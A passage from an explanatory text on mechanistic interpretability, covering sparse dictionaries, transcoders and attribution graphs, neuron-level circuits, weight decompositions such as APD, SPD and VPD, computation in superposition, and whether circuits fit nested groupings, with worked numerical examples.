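x̂ = W_dec f + b_pre

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. In the traditional version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalises active features. The directions have a fixed length because training could otherwise reduce the second penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions.

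The penalty shrinks feature values and sets small ones to 0. For a single feature with true value a, the training objective is (a − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = a − λ/2, or at 0 if a is less than λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a value of 1 becomes 0.8, and values below 0.2 become 0. A higher λ gives fewer active features but a worse reconstruction. Researchers have designed many SAE variants that manage this trade-off differently.

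To find a feature circuit, researchers score each feature's effect on the output, much as they score components, and keep the highest-scoring ones. They often include the reconstruction error, x − x̂, as an extra node, because the model may depend on something the dictionary misses.

Connecting features in different layers is harder, because an MLP block may lie between them and its nonlinear step makes the connection depend on the input. A transcoder replaces the block instead of describing its activations. It reads the block's input and is trained to reproduce the block's output, again through a few active features:

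‖MLP(x) − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

A cross-layer transcoder goes further, and lets each feature read from one layer and write to several later ones.

### Attribution graphs and a reused addition feature

Transcoders make it possible to draw an attribution graph, which shows how features contribute to the output on one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. If attention patterns and normalisation scales are held at their values for that prompt, the direct contribution of a source feature s to a target feature t is

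edge(s→t) = f_s (d_s · e_t)

where f_s is the activation of s, d_s is the direction it writes and e_t is the direction t reads. If f_s is 2 and the product of the directions is 0.4, s contributes 0.8 to t. For features at different positions in the text, d_s first passes through the value and output matrices of an attention head. The graph then omits the weaker nodes and edges. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph doesn't explain why a head attends where it does.

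Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic drew such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). When the model adds 36 and 59, one feature responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it promotes answers ending in 5. Other features estimate the size of the sum.

The same feature is active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, such as a citation where the model must predict the year of a journal volume. If the first volume appeared in 1960, volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995, which requires adding the same final digits. The feature seems to perform one operation in both settings, so calling it polysemantic would be a mistake.

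The feature belongs to the circuits for both addition and citations, so a nested grouping has the same difficulty with it as with s in the toy network. Splitting the activations made the shared part smaller and easier to interpret, but it still serves both tasks. Dividing the feature again by context would produce one copy for sums and another for citations, although the model has one mechanism for both.

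Features of this kind also appear in a model's own neurons, so they are not an artefact of transcoders. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for them among the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They found neurons that track the last digit of a sum, others that track its tens digit, and neurons that distinguish even sums from odd ones.

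### What supernodes hide

An attribution graph may have too many features for anyone to read. Anthropic's researchers therefore grouped features with similar meanings and roles by hand, and drew each group as one "supernode".

Arora and colleagues did something similar with neurons when they asked Llama for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method found 257 important neurons. They selected 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted these into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Scaling the activations of five of the groups changed the model's top answer, but scaling the sixth, "state", did not. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. These tests support most of the groups as wholes, but they don't show that every neuron in a group does the same thing.

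A feature with two roles causes trouble. Suppose features u and v both respond to Texas. Feature u adds 0.5 to the score of "Austin". Feature v adds only 0.1 to it, but also adds 0.4 to a group of features that make the model name some capital. A "Texas" supernode containing both has these edges:

Texas → Austin: 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6

Texas → say a capital: 0.4

Only v makes the model more likely to name a capital, and it might do so on a question about France as well, but the diagram suggests that information about Texas generally has this effect. Moving v into the "say a capital" group would hide its connection to Texas instead. Edges from u and v to the same later feature can also cancel, as a component's edge scores can.

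Since researchers build supernodes separately for each prompt, they could place the same feature under "Texas" in one diagram and "say a capital" in another. Readers who compared only the labels would then miss the shared feature. They could find it if researchers published each supernode's members and their individual edges.

### Sparse circuits without a dictionary

Arora and colleagues question whether finding small circuits requires a learned dictionary. They think earlier comparisons put neurons at an unfair disadvantage by using the MLP block's output. The block's nonlinear step acts on each neuron separately, which makes meaningful quantities more likely to align with individual neurons. Nothing similar favors alignment with the axes of the output.

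They tested this with subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The model had to choose between verbs such as "has" and "have" in four kinds of sentence, including ones where another noun comes between the subject and the verb. For each kind, they selected circuits using 300 pairs of sentences and evaluated them on 40 other pairs with mean ablation.

Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than equally performing circuits made of the numbers in MLP outputs. When Arora and colleagues used integrated gradients to score the nodes, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits. Relevance patching closed this gap, with about 200 neurons reproducing the model's preference almost perfectly, and removing them eliminated nearly all of it. A neuron at two positions in a sentence counts as two nodes.

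The result weakens the case for SAEs as a way of finding small circuits, but it doesn't imply that each neuron has a single role, because a task can depend on only a few neurons even if each of them does something else on other inputs. Descriptions of the neurons in one 500-node agreement circuit include several odd combinations of inputs. One neuron activates positively on the English word "it" and negatively on various Russian nouns and pronouns. Another activates positively at the end of pairs of names joined by "and", and negatively on plural forms in other languages.

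The circuits also have many edges, even though they have relatively few neurons. Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to retain over 80% of the model's preference. In their case studies, they removed 12 neurons by hand because these appeared in the circuits for every dataset and at many positions, and they considered them uninformative about particular tasks. Removing them is reasonable for a diagram of one task, but someone studying shared components would want to keep them.

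Some neurons had clear effects on their own. Changing the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital on most of 50 questions about state capitals. Using neurons also avoids reconstruction errors and the need to train a dictionary.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

Another advantage of neurons is that a model has only one set of them, whereas the features in a dictionary depend partly on how large the researcher makes it. The sparsity penalty helps explain this dependence.

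Suppose two perpendicular features, A and B, sometimes occur alone and sometimes together, always with a value of 1. A dictionary with two directions needs one for each feature. When both occur, the penalty is

λ(1 + 1) = 2λ

A dictionary with three directions can add one that points halfway between A and B. When both features are present, this direction alone can represent them with an activation of √2, so the penalty falls to about 1.41λ. The two-direction and three-direction dictionaries both reconstruct every input perfectly, but the larger one has a lower training loss. Its unit for A stays inactive when A and B occur together.

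This can change the measured overlap between tasks. If the inputs for task 1 contain only A, and those for task 2 contain both A and B, the smaller dictionary gives the feature sets {A} and {A, B}, with a Jaccard index of 0.5. The larger one gives {A} and {AB}, with an index of 0, so the tasks no longer seem to share anything even though the model hasn't changed. A general "parent" feature can similarly split into several specific "children" in larger dictionaries.

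The number of features in a circuit may not reveal this. Arora and colleagues compared SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features on Gemma-2-2B and found that dictionary size made little difference to circuit size.

Even dictionaries of the same size can differ. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite evidence that SAE features are not a unique decomposition of a model's activity. They also cite Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that individual features varied between independently trained SAEs, while the subspaces they occupied were reproducible. Researchers who compare feature circuits should therefore repeat the comparison with several dictionaries and check whether circuits that share few features still use the same subspaces.

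## Splitting weights into mechanisms that overlap

Sparse dictionaries split the vectors that pass between components, but they leave the weights undivided. A researcher can also write the weights as a sum of mechanisms, each of which does one task. A weight of 4 might be 3 from one mechanism and 1 from another, so it doesn't have to belong to a single task. Any set of weights can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways, so it is hard to find the sum that the network actually uses.

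### Why networks would share weights

A layer of 1,000 neurons that reads from 1,000 others has a million weights. If every function needed its own neurons, the layer would run out of neurons while most of those weights were unused. *Circuits in Superposition* (Bushnaq and Mendel, 2024) describes how to pack many small networks into one large network, provided that only a few of the small ones are active on any input. The number that fit depends on how many parameters the small networks have in total, not on how many neurons they have. If the large network has width D and the small ones have width d and the same number of layers, the capacity grows roughly as (D/d)². If each small network had its own block of neurons, only D/d would fit.

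A simplified case shows where the square comes from. Suppose each small network has only one layer, which reads its input along a direction v and writes its output along a direction u. The weights of the large network are the sum of T such pairs:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_T v_Tᵀ

Let all the directions be random and of length 1. In D dimensions, two such directions typically overlap by about 1/√D. If only network 1 is active, the input is v₁, and a later layer that reads along u₁ receives

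u₁ · Wv₁ = 1 + Σ (u₁ · u_t)(v_t · v₁), summed over every other network t

The 1 is the correct output and the rest is interference. Each interference term is about 1/D in size and has a random sign, so T of them add up to about √T/D. With D = 1,000 and T = 10,000, the interference is about 0.1, even though there are ten times as many networks as dimensions. It becomes as large as the signal only when T approaches D², the number of weights. If k networks are active at once, the interference is about √k times larger, which is why the construction needs most of them to be inactive.

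In the full construction, many small networks share each neuron of the large network. A reader calculated in a comment on *Circuits in Superposition* that most of the terms each neuron adds up are noise. Some of this noise passes to the next layer, and the paper's original calculation underestimated how fast it builds up. *Circuits in Superposition 2* corrects the error with a slightly different construction.

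*Rotations in Superposition* tests the updated framework with a hand-coded MLP that performs many rotations of two-dimensional inputs. According to a comment on that post, the framework works when T(d/D)² is below 0.004. At that limit, packing fits more small networks than separate blocks do only if D is more than 250 times d. When D is 1,000 times d, packing fits 4,000 small networks, compared with 1,000 for separate blocks.

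Other constructions give different capacities. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues showed in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) that a network of width d can emulate a sparse circuit of logic gates of width about d^1.5. They add layers that correct errors, so the circuit can also be deep. Adler and Shavit proved upper and lower bounds on the neurons and parameters that such computation requires in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024).

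These results show what networks could do, but not what training produces. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, looked for shared weights in small networks trained on logical formulas. In their explanatory example, neurons 4 and 10 both compute "x₃ and x₆". Each neuron gives both inputs a weight of 1 and computes ReLU(x₃ + x₆ − 1), which is 1 only if both inputs are 1. Another formula could use neuron 10 with a different partner. Neuron 10 would then be polysemantic, but the pair of neurons 4 and 10 would not. Adler and colleagues examined the signs of the weights in trained networks, mostly with one hidden layer, and found codes of this kind. Accuracy broke down when the formulas became too large for the codes to fit.

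Trained networks may also share weights in ways that the theory doesn't describe. The theoretical constructions generally rely on most weights being zero or negligible, but *Compressed Computation* (2025) reports dense circuits in a toy model of a similar logical task.

### Weights as a sum of simple pieces

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), a method meant to recover the separate mechanisms from a trained network. APD splits the network's weights θ into parameter components P₁, P₂ and so on, which should add up to θ. Each component should be simple, and the network should need few of them on any one input. A component can include weights from any number of heads, neurons and layers.

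Simplicity here means low rank. A matrix of rank one reads its input along one direction and writes along one direction, and a matrix of rank r needs r such pairs. Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

faithfulness = ‖θ − Σ P_c‖²

minimality = difference between the outputs of the network with weights θ and with weights Σ s_c P_c

simplicity = Σ s_c Σ |λ|ᵖ

For each input, s_c is 1 for the pieces with the highest attribution scores and 0 for the rest. The λs are the strengths of a piece's read-write pairs in each layer, and p is usually less than 1, which favours a few strong pairs over many weak ones. With p = 0.5, one pair of strength 4 gives a penalty of 2, while two pairs of strength 2 give a penalty of 2.83.

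A two-by-two matrix shows what the losses reward. Suppose a layer has the weights W = [4 2; 3 −1], with the semicolon separating the rows, and receives only the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1). Its outputs are (6, 2) and (2, 4). One way to split it is

A = [3 3; 1 1] and B = [1 −1; 2 −2]

The matrices A and B each have rank one and add up to W. On the input (1, 1), A outputs (6, 2) and B outputs (0, 0). On (1, −1), A outputs (0, 0) and B outputs (2, 4). Only one matrix therefore contributes to the output on each of these inputs, although both contribute to all four weights of W. Removing A would eliminate the response to (1, 1) without affecting the response to (1, −1), which no change to a single weight of W could do.

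Splitting W by columns gives [4 0; 3 0] and [0 2; 0 −1]. These also have rank one and add up to W, but computing W's output on either input requires both. Using only the better piece gives a squared error of 5 on either input. APD would therefore select A and B if it could use only one piece per input. If the inputs were (1, 0) and (0, 1) instead, the columns would be the better split. The right decomposition depends on the data as well as the weights, so a researcher who leaves out some kinds of input may get a different set of mechanisms.

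### Recovering known mechanisms

Braun and colleagues tested APD on toy networks whose mechanisms they believed they knew. One was Elhage and colleagues' toy model of superposition, with five features stored in two dimensions. Its weight matrix has five columns, one per feature, and only one column matters when a single feature is present. Standard methods such as singular value decomposition can split this matrix into at most two pieces, because its rank is two. APD found five pieces, which pointed in almost the same directions as the columns, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, but were about 11% shorter. In a larger version with 40 features in ten dimensions, the similarity was 0.996 and the pieces were about 7% shorter than the columns.

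Braun and colleagues took the columns as the true mechanisms partly because they add up to the matrix, are simple and are needed one at a time, the same properties that APD optimises for. The test therefore shows that the optimisation can find such a solution, but not that these are the right properties to optimise for.

In a harder test, the network had to compute x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs with only 50 neurons. Using one neuron per function, it could have computed only half of them. APD found a piece for each of the 100 functions, and the pieces used the same overlapping sets of neurons as the original network. When Braun and colleagues ablated half the pieces at random, the output barely changed if they kept the piece for the active input, but the error rose sharply if they removed it. Some pieces also performed part of a second function.

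With the 50 neurons spread over two layers, APD still recovered pieces that each computed mainly one function and used neurons in both layers, but more of the pieces now combined two functions. In a hand-coded network that computes four curves, each with its own ten neurons, typically in both layers, APD roughly separated the four but put some weights in the wrong piece. This result was the best-looking example from many runs, and small changes in the settings led to very different results.

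APD's results were sensitive to the number of pieces it could use per input, among other settings. On average, one of the 100 inputs was active at a time. When allowed an average of 1.28 pieces, APD spread some functions over several pieces, and when allowed exactly 1, it merged more pairs of functions into one piece. In the two-layer network, restricting each piece to rank one in each layer almost eliminated both problems.

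APD also requires a lot of memory, because each piece can contain as many numbers as the whole network. For a network with 28 million weights, ten thousand such pieces would contain 280 billion numbers. A rank-one piece of a 768-by-768 matrix can be stored with only 1,536 numbers, compared with 589,824 for an unrestricted piece.

### Random ablation of rank-one pieces

Pieces can meet all three requirements and still have nothing to do with how the original network works. Someone could train a separate expert network for each task, use each expert's weights as a piece, and add a last piece equal to θ minus all the others. The pieces would add up to θ exactly, and each task would need only one of them. Braun and colleagues exclude this by also requiring that the unneeded pieces can be removed in any combination, wholly or in part, without changing the output. The experts fail this requirement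 because leaving in half of the irrelevant ones would clearly change it. But APD never tests these combinations directly. It estimates each piece's effect from gradients, which can miss effects, as attribution scores for components can.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD; Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) makes this requirement part of training. SPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one subcomponents. An auxiliary network predicts the causal importance g of each subcomponent on each input, from 0 (removable) to 1 (necessary). SPD then multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between g and 1, and trains the altered network to give the same output as the original. A penalty on g pushes it toward 0 for as many subcomponents as possible.

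In the example above, on the input (1, 1), A can have an importance of 1 and B an importance of 0, because the output is (6, 2) whatever random number multiplies B. If the pieces are the columns instead, and the first has an importance of 1 and the second 0, the output is (4, 3) + m(2, −1), where m is the random number multiplying the second column. This equals (6, 2) only when m is 1, so SPD would have to label both columns as necessary, which would give a higher loss.

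In a language model, the same word can matter in one place and not in another. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) gives the example of a text that mentions a river bank and then a bank manager. If the importance of a piece depends only on the vector it receives, the piece gets the same score at both occurrences of "bank", even if later heads attend to only one of them. The paper therefore adapts the importance function to sequences.

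### A small language model in 10,000 pieces

In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues applied a stricter version of SPD to all four layers of the 67-million-parameter language model in which they found attention pieces that span several heads. Random ablation can miss the most damaging combinations of pieces, so their version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), also searches for these combinations and trains against them. The search can change only pieces that VPD has labelled as at least partly removable.

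The decomposition could use up to 38,912 rank-one pieces but used only about 10,000. Each position in a text needed 205 of these on average. The table compares versions of the decomposed model by their prediction loss. The last column gives the share of its training that the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

| Version | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
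| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces intact | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Removable pieces randomly reduced | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |

A 0.23 increase in loss is enough to put the model back at an early stage of its training, so the pieces labelled as removable must still contribute something to its performance.

Combinations chosen to be harmful do far more damage. After 20 steps of searching for one, the KL divergence (a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ) between the resulting predictions and the original model's was 0.83. After 160 steps it was 25.3, so the labels fail completely under a longer search. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that full robustness may not be desirable. The search also produces weights that the network never has, so the failures it finds call for the same caution as the unreachable states of a path tree.

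VPD avoids one problem of feature dictionaries, which can keep splitting features as they grow. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a stricter definition of "in use" than the one behind the figure of 10,000). The number of active transcoder features, by contrast, grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. Redundant copies of a piece don't help VPD because random ablation would switch on several copies at once and make the output too large.

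VPD also reproduced the model's predictions better than transcoders trained in the usual way, for a given number of active parts. That advantage disappeared when Bushnaq and colleagues trained and tested both methods on a range of matching objectives, although VPD depended less on its training objective.

They then looked for the pieces that make the model continue "The princess lost" with "her", which it does with probability 0.586. A search that removed everything outside the circuit found six pieces, which raised the probability to 0.895. But some combinations of the supposedly irrelevant pieces lowered it to less than 0.0005. A search that took such combinations into account needed 150 pieces, and the combinations then lowered the probability only to 0.443. The six pieces can produce "her", but they leave out whatever normally suppresses the alternatives. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect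 that most circuit searches have this problem, since most test a circuit with everything else removed in one fixed way.

The circuit for "The prince lost his crown" had 160 pieces, 95 of which were also in the princess circuit at the same positions, for a Jaccard index of 95/215 = 0.44. The shared pieces include a pathway that detects the verb "lost" and promotes pronouns, but not the pieces that carry the information "female" from "princess". The two searches used different penalties on circuit size, which may account for some of the difference. Even so, splitting the weights hasn't given each prompt its own pieces, though it does let a researcher identify which part of a matrix both prompts use.

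Some pieces are still polysemantic. One piece in the princess circuit responds to female names and words about women, but also in various other contexts, many of them scientific.

The decomposition also allows precise edits. Bushnaq and colleagues found a piece that is active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", and changed the direction it writes so that the model would complete them as surprised faces. This manual edit needed no training examples. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same matrix with LoRA, a standard method. With ten training examples, LoRA caused less unwanted change near the emoticons than the manual edit but more in text overall. With 947 examples, LoRA caused less unwanted change than the manual edit both near the emoticons and overall.

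### How many pieces make one mechanism

Restricting pieces to rank one makes the method affordable, but a rank-one piece isn't necessarily one mechanism. It can contain several. If two mechanisms write along the same direction u and read along v₁ and v₂, their sum is

uv₁ᵀ + uv₂ᵀ = u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ

which also has rank one. *Ping pong computation in superposition* describes a network with 64 circuits in which this happens on a larger scale. Groups of eight circuits share the same source or target neurons, so a decomposition could merge each group into one piece.

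VPD discourages such merging by penalizing pieces more heavily when they are needed often. A piece with an importance of 1 on n positions has a penalty of n log₂(1 + n), ignoring a constant. A merged piece needed on six positions has a penalty of 16.8, while two separate pieces needed on three positions each have a total penalty of 12. Bushnaq and colleagues still saw signs of merging in some decompositions, where a piece seemed to do one thing when its input was strongly positive and something unrelated when it was strongly negative.

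A mechanism can also need several pieces, for example if it spans two layers. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* leaves the grouping to a further step. Braun and colleagues had already proposed a principle for it, which is to choose the groups that give the shortest description of what the network does on each input. With C groups, naming an active one takes log₂ C bits, and each rank-one piece in it takes another α bits to say how strongly it acts:

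description length = Σ over active groups of (log₂ C + α × number of pieces)

Suppose C is 1,024, so that naming a group takes 10 bits. Two pieces are both needed on 60 inputs, and each is needed without the other on 20 more. As separate groups, each active on 80 inputs, they take 160 × (10 + α) bits. As one group, active on 100 inputs, they take 100 × (10 + 2α) bits. Merging them takes fewer bits when α = 8 (2,600 instead of 2,880), but more when α = 20 (5,000 instead of 4,800). The two totals are equal at α = 15.

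The network doesn't determine α. Braun and colleagues introduce it as the precision of the attribution scores, but say it effectively sets the resolution of the decomposition. At α = 0, all the pieces merge into the original network, and as α grows without limit, every piece stays separate. Two researchers who agree on every rank-one piece could therefore count different numbers of mechanisms if they choose different values of α.

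Bushnaq and colleagues developed a method based on description length for grouping the pieces, but rarely used it because most pieces were interpretable on their own. One group it found contains one piece from the layer 1 value matrix and two from the layer 2 value matrix, all of which respond mainly to opening angle brackets. This is a plausible example of a mechanism that spans layers in a language model, though the main evidence is that the pieces are needed on similar tokens.

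It remains unclear whether the shortest description of a network's weights identifies the mechanisms the network uses. The best argument that it does is that the known constructions for computing in superposition add mechanisms together in the weights, so a network that worked this way would have a short description of this kind. But training optimizes for accurate predictions rather than short descriptions, and a trained network may not consist of separable mechanisms at all. The measure of simplicity also depends on the architecture. Braun and colleagues point out that APD may assign a higher rank to a computation spread across several layers than to the same computation in a single layer, and so have more difficulty finding the multi-layer version.

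## Sorting components and features into nested groups

Researchers can group a network's components into mechanisms, the mechanisms into families, and the families into larger families. The grouping is nested if any two groups are either disjoint or one contains the other. Nested groupings are easy to read, but clustering software will produce one from almost any data, so researchers have to check separately whether the network's components fit one.

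### Cities and semilattices

The best-known argument against nested groupings is about town planning. In *A City is Not a Tree* (1965), the architect Christopher Alexander argued that planners design cities as trees, while cities that grow over centuries have many overlapping units. One of his examples is a street corner in Berkeley, where people waiting at a traffic light read the newspapers in a rack outside a drugstore. The traffic light, pavement and newsrack work together as one unit, and the drugstore, its entrance and the newsrack form another. The newsrack belongs to both units, as s belongs to both circuits in the toy network, {a, b, s} and {c, d, s}.

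Alexander proposed the semilattice instead, which he defined as a collection of groups that also contains the shared part of any two overlapping groups. The collection of two toy circuits meets this condition once {s} is added to it.

A semilattice can contain far more groups than a tree. Twenty elements allow at most 19 groups of two or more in a tree, because each group has to join at least two smaller groups or single elements, and after 19 joins only one group is left. A semilattice can contain every possible group of two or more, which makes

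2²⁰ − 20 − 1 = 1,048,555

A similar count applies to circuits. Each component has a membership pattern, the set of tasks that use it. With n tasks there are 2ⁿ − 1 possible patterns, leaving out components that no task uses. A tree with one copy of each component has room for at most 2n − 1 of them, one for each single task and n − 1 for larger sets of tasks. For two tasks both numbers are 3, so a tree always fits. For six tasks there are 63 possible patterns, and a tree has room for only 11. The 17 components that all six tasks share in Llama-3.2-3B can form the trunk. As in the earlier example with three tasks, the difficulty comes from components that serve conflicting combinations of tasks.

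Alexander thought a city needs the right overlap for its functions. He did not value overlap in itself, and pointed out that a garbage can is full of it. Similarly, a long list of shared components doesn't show that a network is well organised.

Harary and Rockey (1976), in *A city is not a semilattice either*, objected that Alexander's units keep changing, from traffic lights to whole neighbourhoods to the areas that schools and clubs serve. Someone who compares a circuit of heads with a circuit of neurons makes the same mistake. Harary and Rockey also preferred to describe a city by its connections. They defined a semilattice as a structure in which any two points have a least upper bound, a point that leads to both and to which every other such point also leads. A grid of streets fails this condition. Two attention heads that both feed the same two later heads also fail it, because neither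 earlier head leads to the other.

The disagreement is partly about what to describe. Any set of circuits becomes a semilattice in Alexander's sense once we add all their overlaps to the set as groups, but the resulting list of groups doesn't record how the components are connected.

### Strong links inside groups, weak links between them

A few overlaps may not matter much if the links between groups are weak. Herbert Simon argued in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) that most complex systems in nature are "nearly decomposable" in this way. His example is a perfectly insulated building whose rooms have thick walls between them and thin partitions inside. If the temperatures start uneven, each room settles to a single temperature within hours, while the differences between rooms take days to disappear. One can therefore study each room on its own over a few hours, though over days the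 rooms affect one another, only through their average temperatures.

Simon also offered a reason to expect such systems. In his example, two watchmakers build watches of 1,000 parts, and an unfinished assembly falls apart whenever its maker is interrupted. One builds the whole watch at once, while the other makes stable subassemblies of ten parts and combines those. Simon estimates that the first watchmaker takes about 4,000 times as long if the chance of an interruption is 1% for each part added. Evolution should therefore reach complex forms mainly through stable intermediate ones.

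The argument applies only loosely to neural networks, because training adjusts all the weights together and doesn't assemble finished parts. Simon also made an exception for the economy, where consumption is strongly linked to most other subsystems. A shared component is a similar exception. In the toy network, both tasks fail without s, so the network isn't nearly decomposable into two tasks, even if the weights connecting s to its consumers are small.

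In a passage reproduced in the reading notes *The Architecture of Complexity by Simon, H. A. (1962)*, Simon conceded that we may largely fail to observe or understand important systems that are complex but not hierarchical. Interpretability has the same problem if researchers mainly publish the circuits they can draw as neat diagrams.

### What each place for s misreports

There are three main ways to fit s into a tree. The table shows the mistake a reader would make by taking each literally.

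| Choice | Groups | Mistaken conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Give s to task 1 | {a, b, s}, {c, d} | Removing the first group leaves task 2 intact |
| Copy s | {a, b, s₁}, {c, d, s₂} | One can edit s for task 1 without affecting task 2 |
| Give s its own group | {a, b}, {c, d}, {s} | Each pair can perform its task alone |

If a shared component is copied into each task's group, the copies need a note that they are the same component, as in a path tree. If it is placed in a separate group, that group needs a note saying which tasks use it. With either note, the diagram is no longer just a tree.

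The best choice depends partly on how unequal the two uses are. If removing s lowers task 1 by 60 percentage points and task 2 by 1, assigning s to task 1 is a reasonable approximation. If removing s lowers both by 60, that assignment leaves out half of what s does.

### How to test for a tree

Researchers often summarise similarities with a dendrogram, a tree diagram in which similar items join low down and dissimilar ones join higher up. The distance between two items in the diagram is the height at which they join. Distances from a perfect dendrogram satisfy the ultrametric inequality, which for any three items x, y and z is

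d(x, z) ≤ max(d(x, y), d(y, z))

In other words, the two largest of the three distances must be equal.

Suppose three tasks use 100 components between them, in the following combinations:

| Used by | 1 only | 2 only | 3 only | 1 and 2 | 2 and 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components | 20 | 20 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 15 |

If distance is 1 minus the Jaccard index, tasks 1 and 2 are 0.63 apart, tasks 2 and 3 are 0.69 apart, and tasks 1 and 3 are 0.81 apart. The two largest distances differ, so the ultrametric inequality fails. Average linkage, a standard clustering method, would still produce a dendrogram. It would join tasks 1 and 2 at a height of 0.63 and add task 3 at 0.75, the average of its distances to tasks 1 and 2. The cophenetic correlation, which compares the original distances with the heights at which pairs join, is 0.76, and a perfect fit would give 1.

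The misfit comes from the ten components that only tasks 2 and 3 use. Without them, the distances would be 0.57, 0.79 and 0.79, which fit a dendrogram exactly.

But the distances can be misleading. Suppose task 1 uses components p and q, task 2 uses q and r, and task 3 uses r and p. The distance between every pair of tasks is 2/3, so the inequality holds, yet each component is shared by a different pair of tasks and no tree can place all three components. The opposite error can occur when circuits differ in size. If we remove the ten conflicting components from the earlier example and give task 2 another 20 components of its own, the distances become 0.67, 0.79 and 0.83. The inequality fails again, although the membership patterns now fit a tree.

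Examining the patterns directly is safer. Two patterns conflict if they overlap and neither contains the other. The measure of misfit is the smallest number of components one must copy or reassign to remove every conflict, which is 10 in the example with 100 components.

The count of conflicts also needs a baseline. A researcher could shuffle the table of components and tasks many times, keeping each circuit's size and the number of tasks that use each component fixed, and check whether the real table has fewer conflicts than the shuffled ones.

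Unreliable searches make the test harder, because they create conflicts that aren't in the network. If a search finds each true member of a circuit 90% of the time, a component that serves all six tasks will appear in all six circuits only 0.9⁶ = 53% of the time. Otherwise it will seem to serve only some of the tasks, and that pattern may conflict with another component's. Repeated searches are therefore as important for testing a tree as for comparing two circuits.

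### Clusters of neurons and masks over weights

Early studies of modularity looked for groups in the weights themselves. They treated the network as a graph, with neurons as nodes and the sizes of the weights as link strengths, and divided it into clusters with few strong links between them. A common measure of the division is the normalised cut, or n-cut:

n-cut = Σ over clusters of (strength of links leaving the cluster / total strength of links at its neurons)

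Links inside a cluster count twice in the denominator, once for each end. If every link in the toy network has a strength of 1 and we leave out the input, the clusters {a, b, s} and {c, d} have an n-cut of 1/5 + 1/3 = 0.53. If the links from s are a tenth as strong, the n-cut falls to 0.09.

*Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) reported n-cuts consistently lower than chance would predict. Pruning, which removes weak weights, lowered them further. Dropout did too, which is more surprising because one might expect a neuron that can't rely on any particular input to spread its weights widely. For a given dataset and training method, the n-cut had little relation to accuracy.

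*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) also uses shuffling to compare networks with chance. One of its tests counts the networks that are more clusterable than all 50 versions of themselves with shuffled weights. If the arrangement of the weights made no difference, about one network in 51 would pass.

A low n-cut shows that the weights are more clustered than random ones, but not that each cluster has a function. The method also puts every neuron in exactly one cluster, so it can't show that a neuron belongs to two.

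Masks over individual weights avoid this restriction. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) uses a method similar to the one Mondorf and colleagues later used for string edits, but it learns a switch for each weight instead of each activation. Each subtask has its own mask, so the masks can overlap in any way.

The method also tests whether the selected weights serve only that subtask. The researcher inverts the mask, keeping only the weights it had removed. If the selected weights serve only the original subtask, the inverted network should fail on that subtask and still perform the other one. In the toy network, inverting the mask for task 1 would leave c and d without s, so task 2 would also fail, showing that the two tasks share s.

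### Nested skills in entangled neurons

Skills can form a hierarchy even if the neurons that implement them don't. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) demonstrated this with an artificial task based on parity, which is whether the number of 1s in a set of bits is odd or even. Each simple skill is to compute the parity of four particular bits out of 64. A composite skill combines four simple ones, so its answer is the parity of 16 bits.

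When Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on the composite skill alone, none learned it within 2 billion examples. When they also included the four simple skills, 27 of 40 learned the composite one, typically within 200 million examples. They suggest that the first hidden layer computes the four simple parities and the second combines them. Networks with only one hidden layer learned it less often (19 of 40) and much more slowly.

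Simon described a similar effect with a safe that has ten dials of 100 settings each. Opening it by trial and error takes about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average falls to about 500. The simple skills provide a similar intermediate signal, so the network is the closest case here to Simon's watchmaker. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the task is contrived.

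Skills that depend on other skills don't necessarily form nested groups. If one composite skill used simple skills 0 and 1 and another used 1 and 2, skill 1 would have two parents. Michaud and colleagues avoided such overlap in their next experiment. They trained networks on two separate families of skills, each with three simple skills and their composite, so the skills themselves formed a perfect nested grouping.

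They then tried to keep the first family's composite skill and remove the second's. They pruned neurons, starting with those that mattered least to the first skill, and retrained briefly on that skill. The retraining was too short to learn the skill from scratch, so any recovery depended on what remained in the network. The pruned network could often recover some performance on the second composite skill too. So the neurons weren't grouped the way the skills were, though entanglement varied with the random seed, and in some networks the two families separated cleanly.

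Further training could separate them. Michaud and colleagues trained a network on the first skill with a penalty on the overall size of each neuron's weights:

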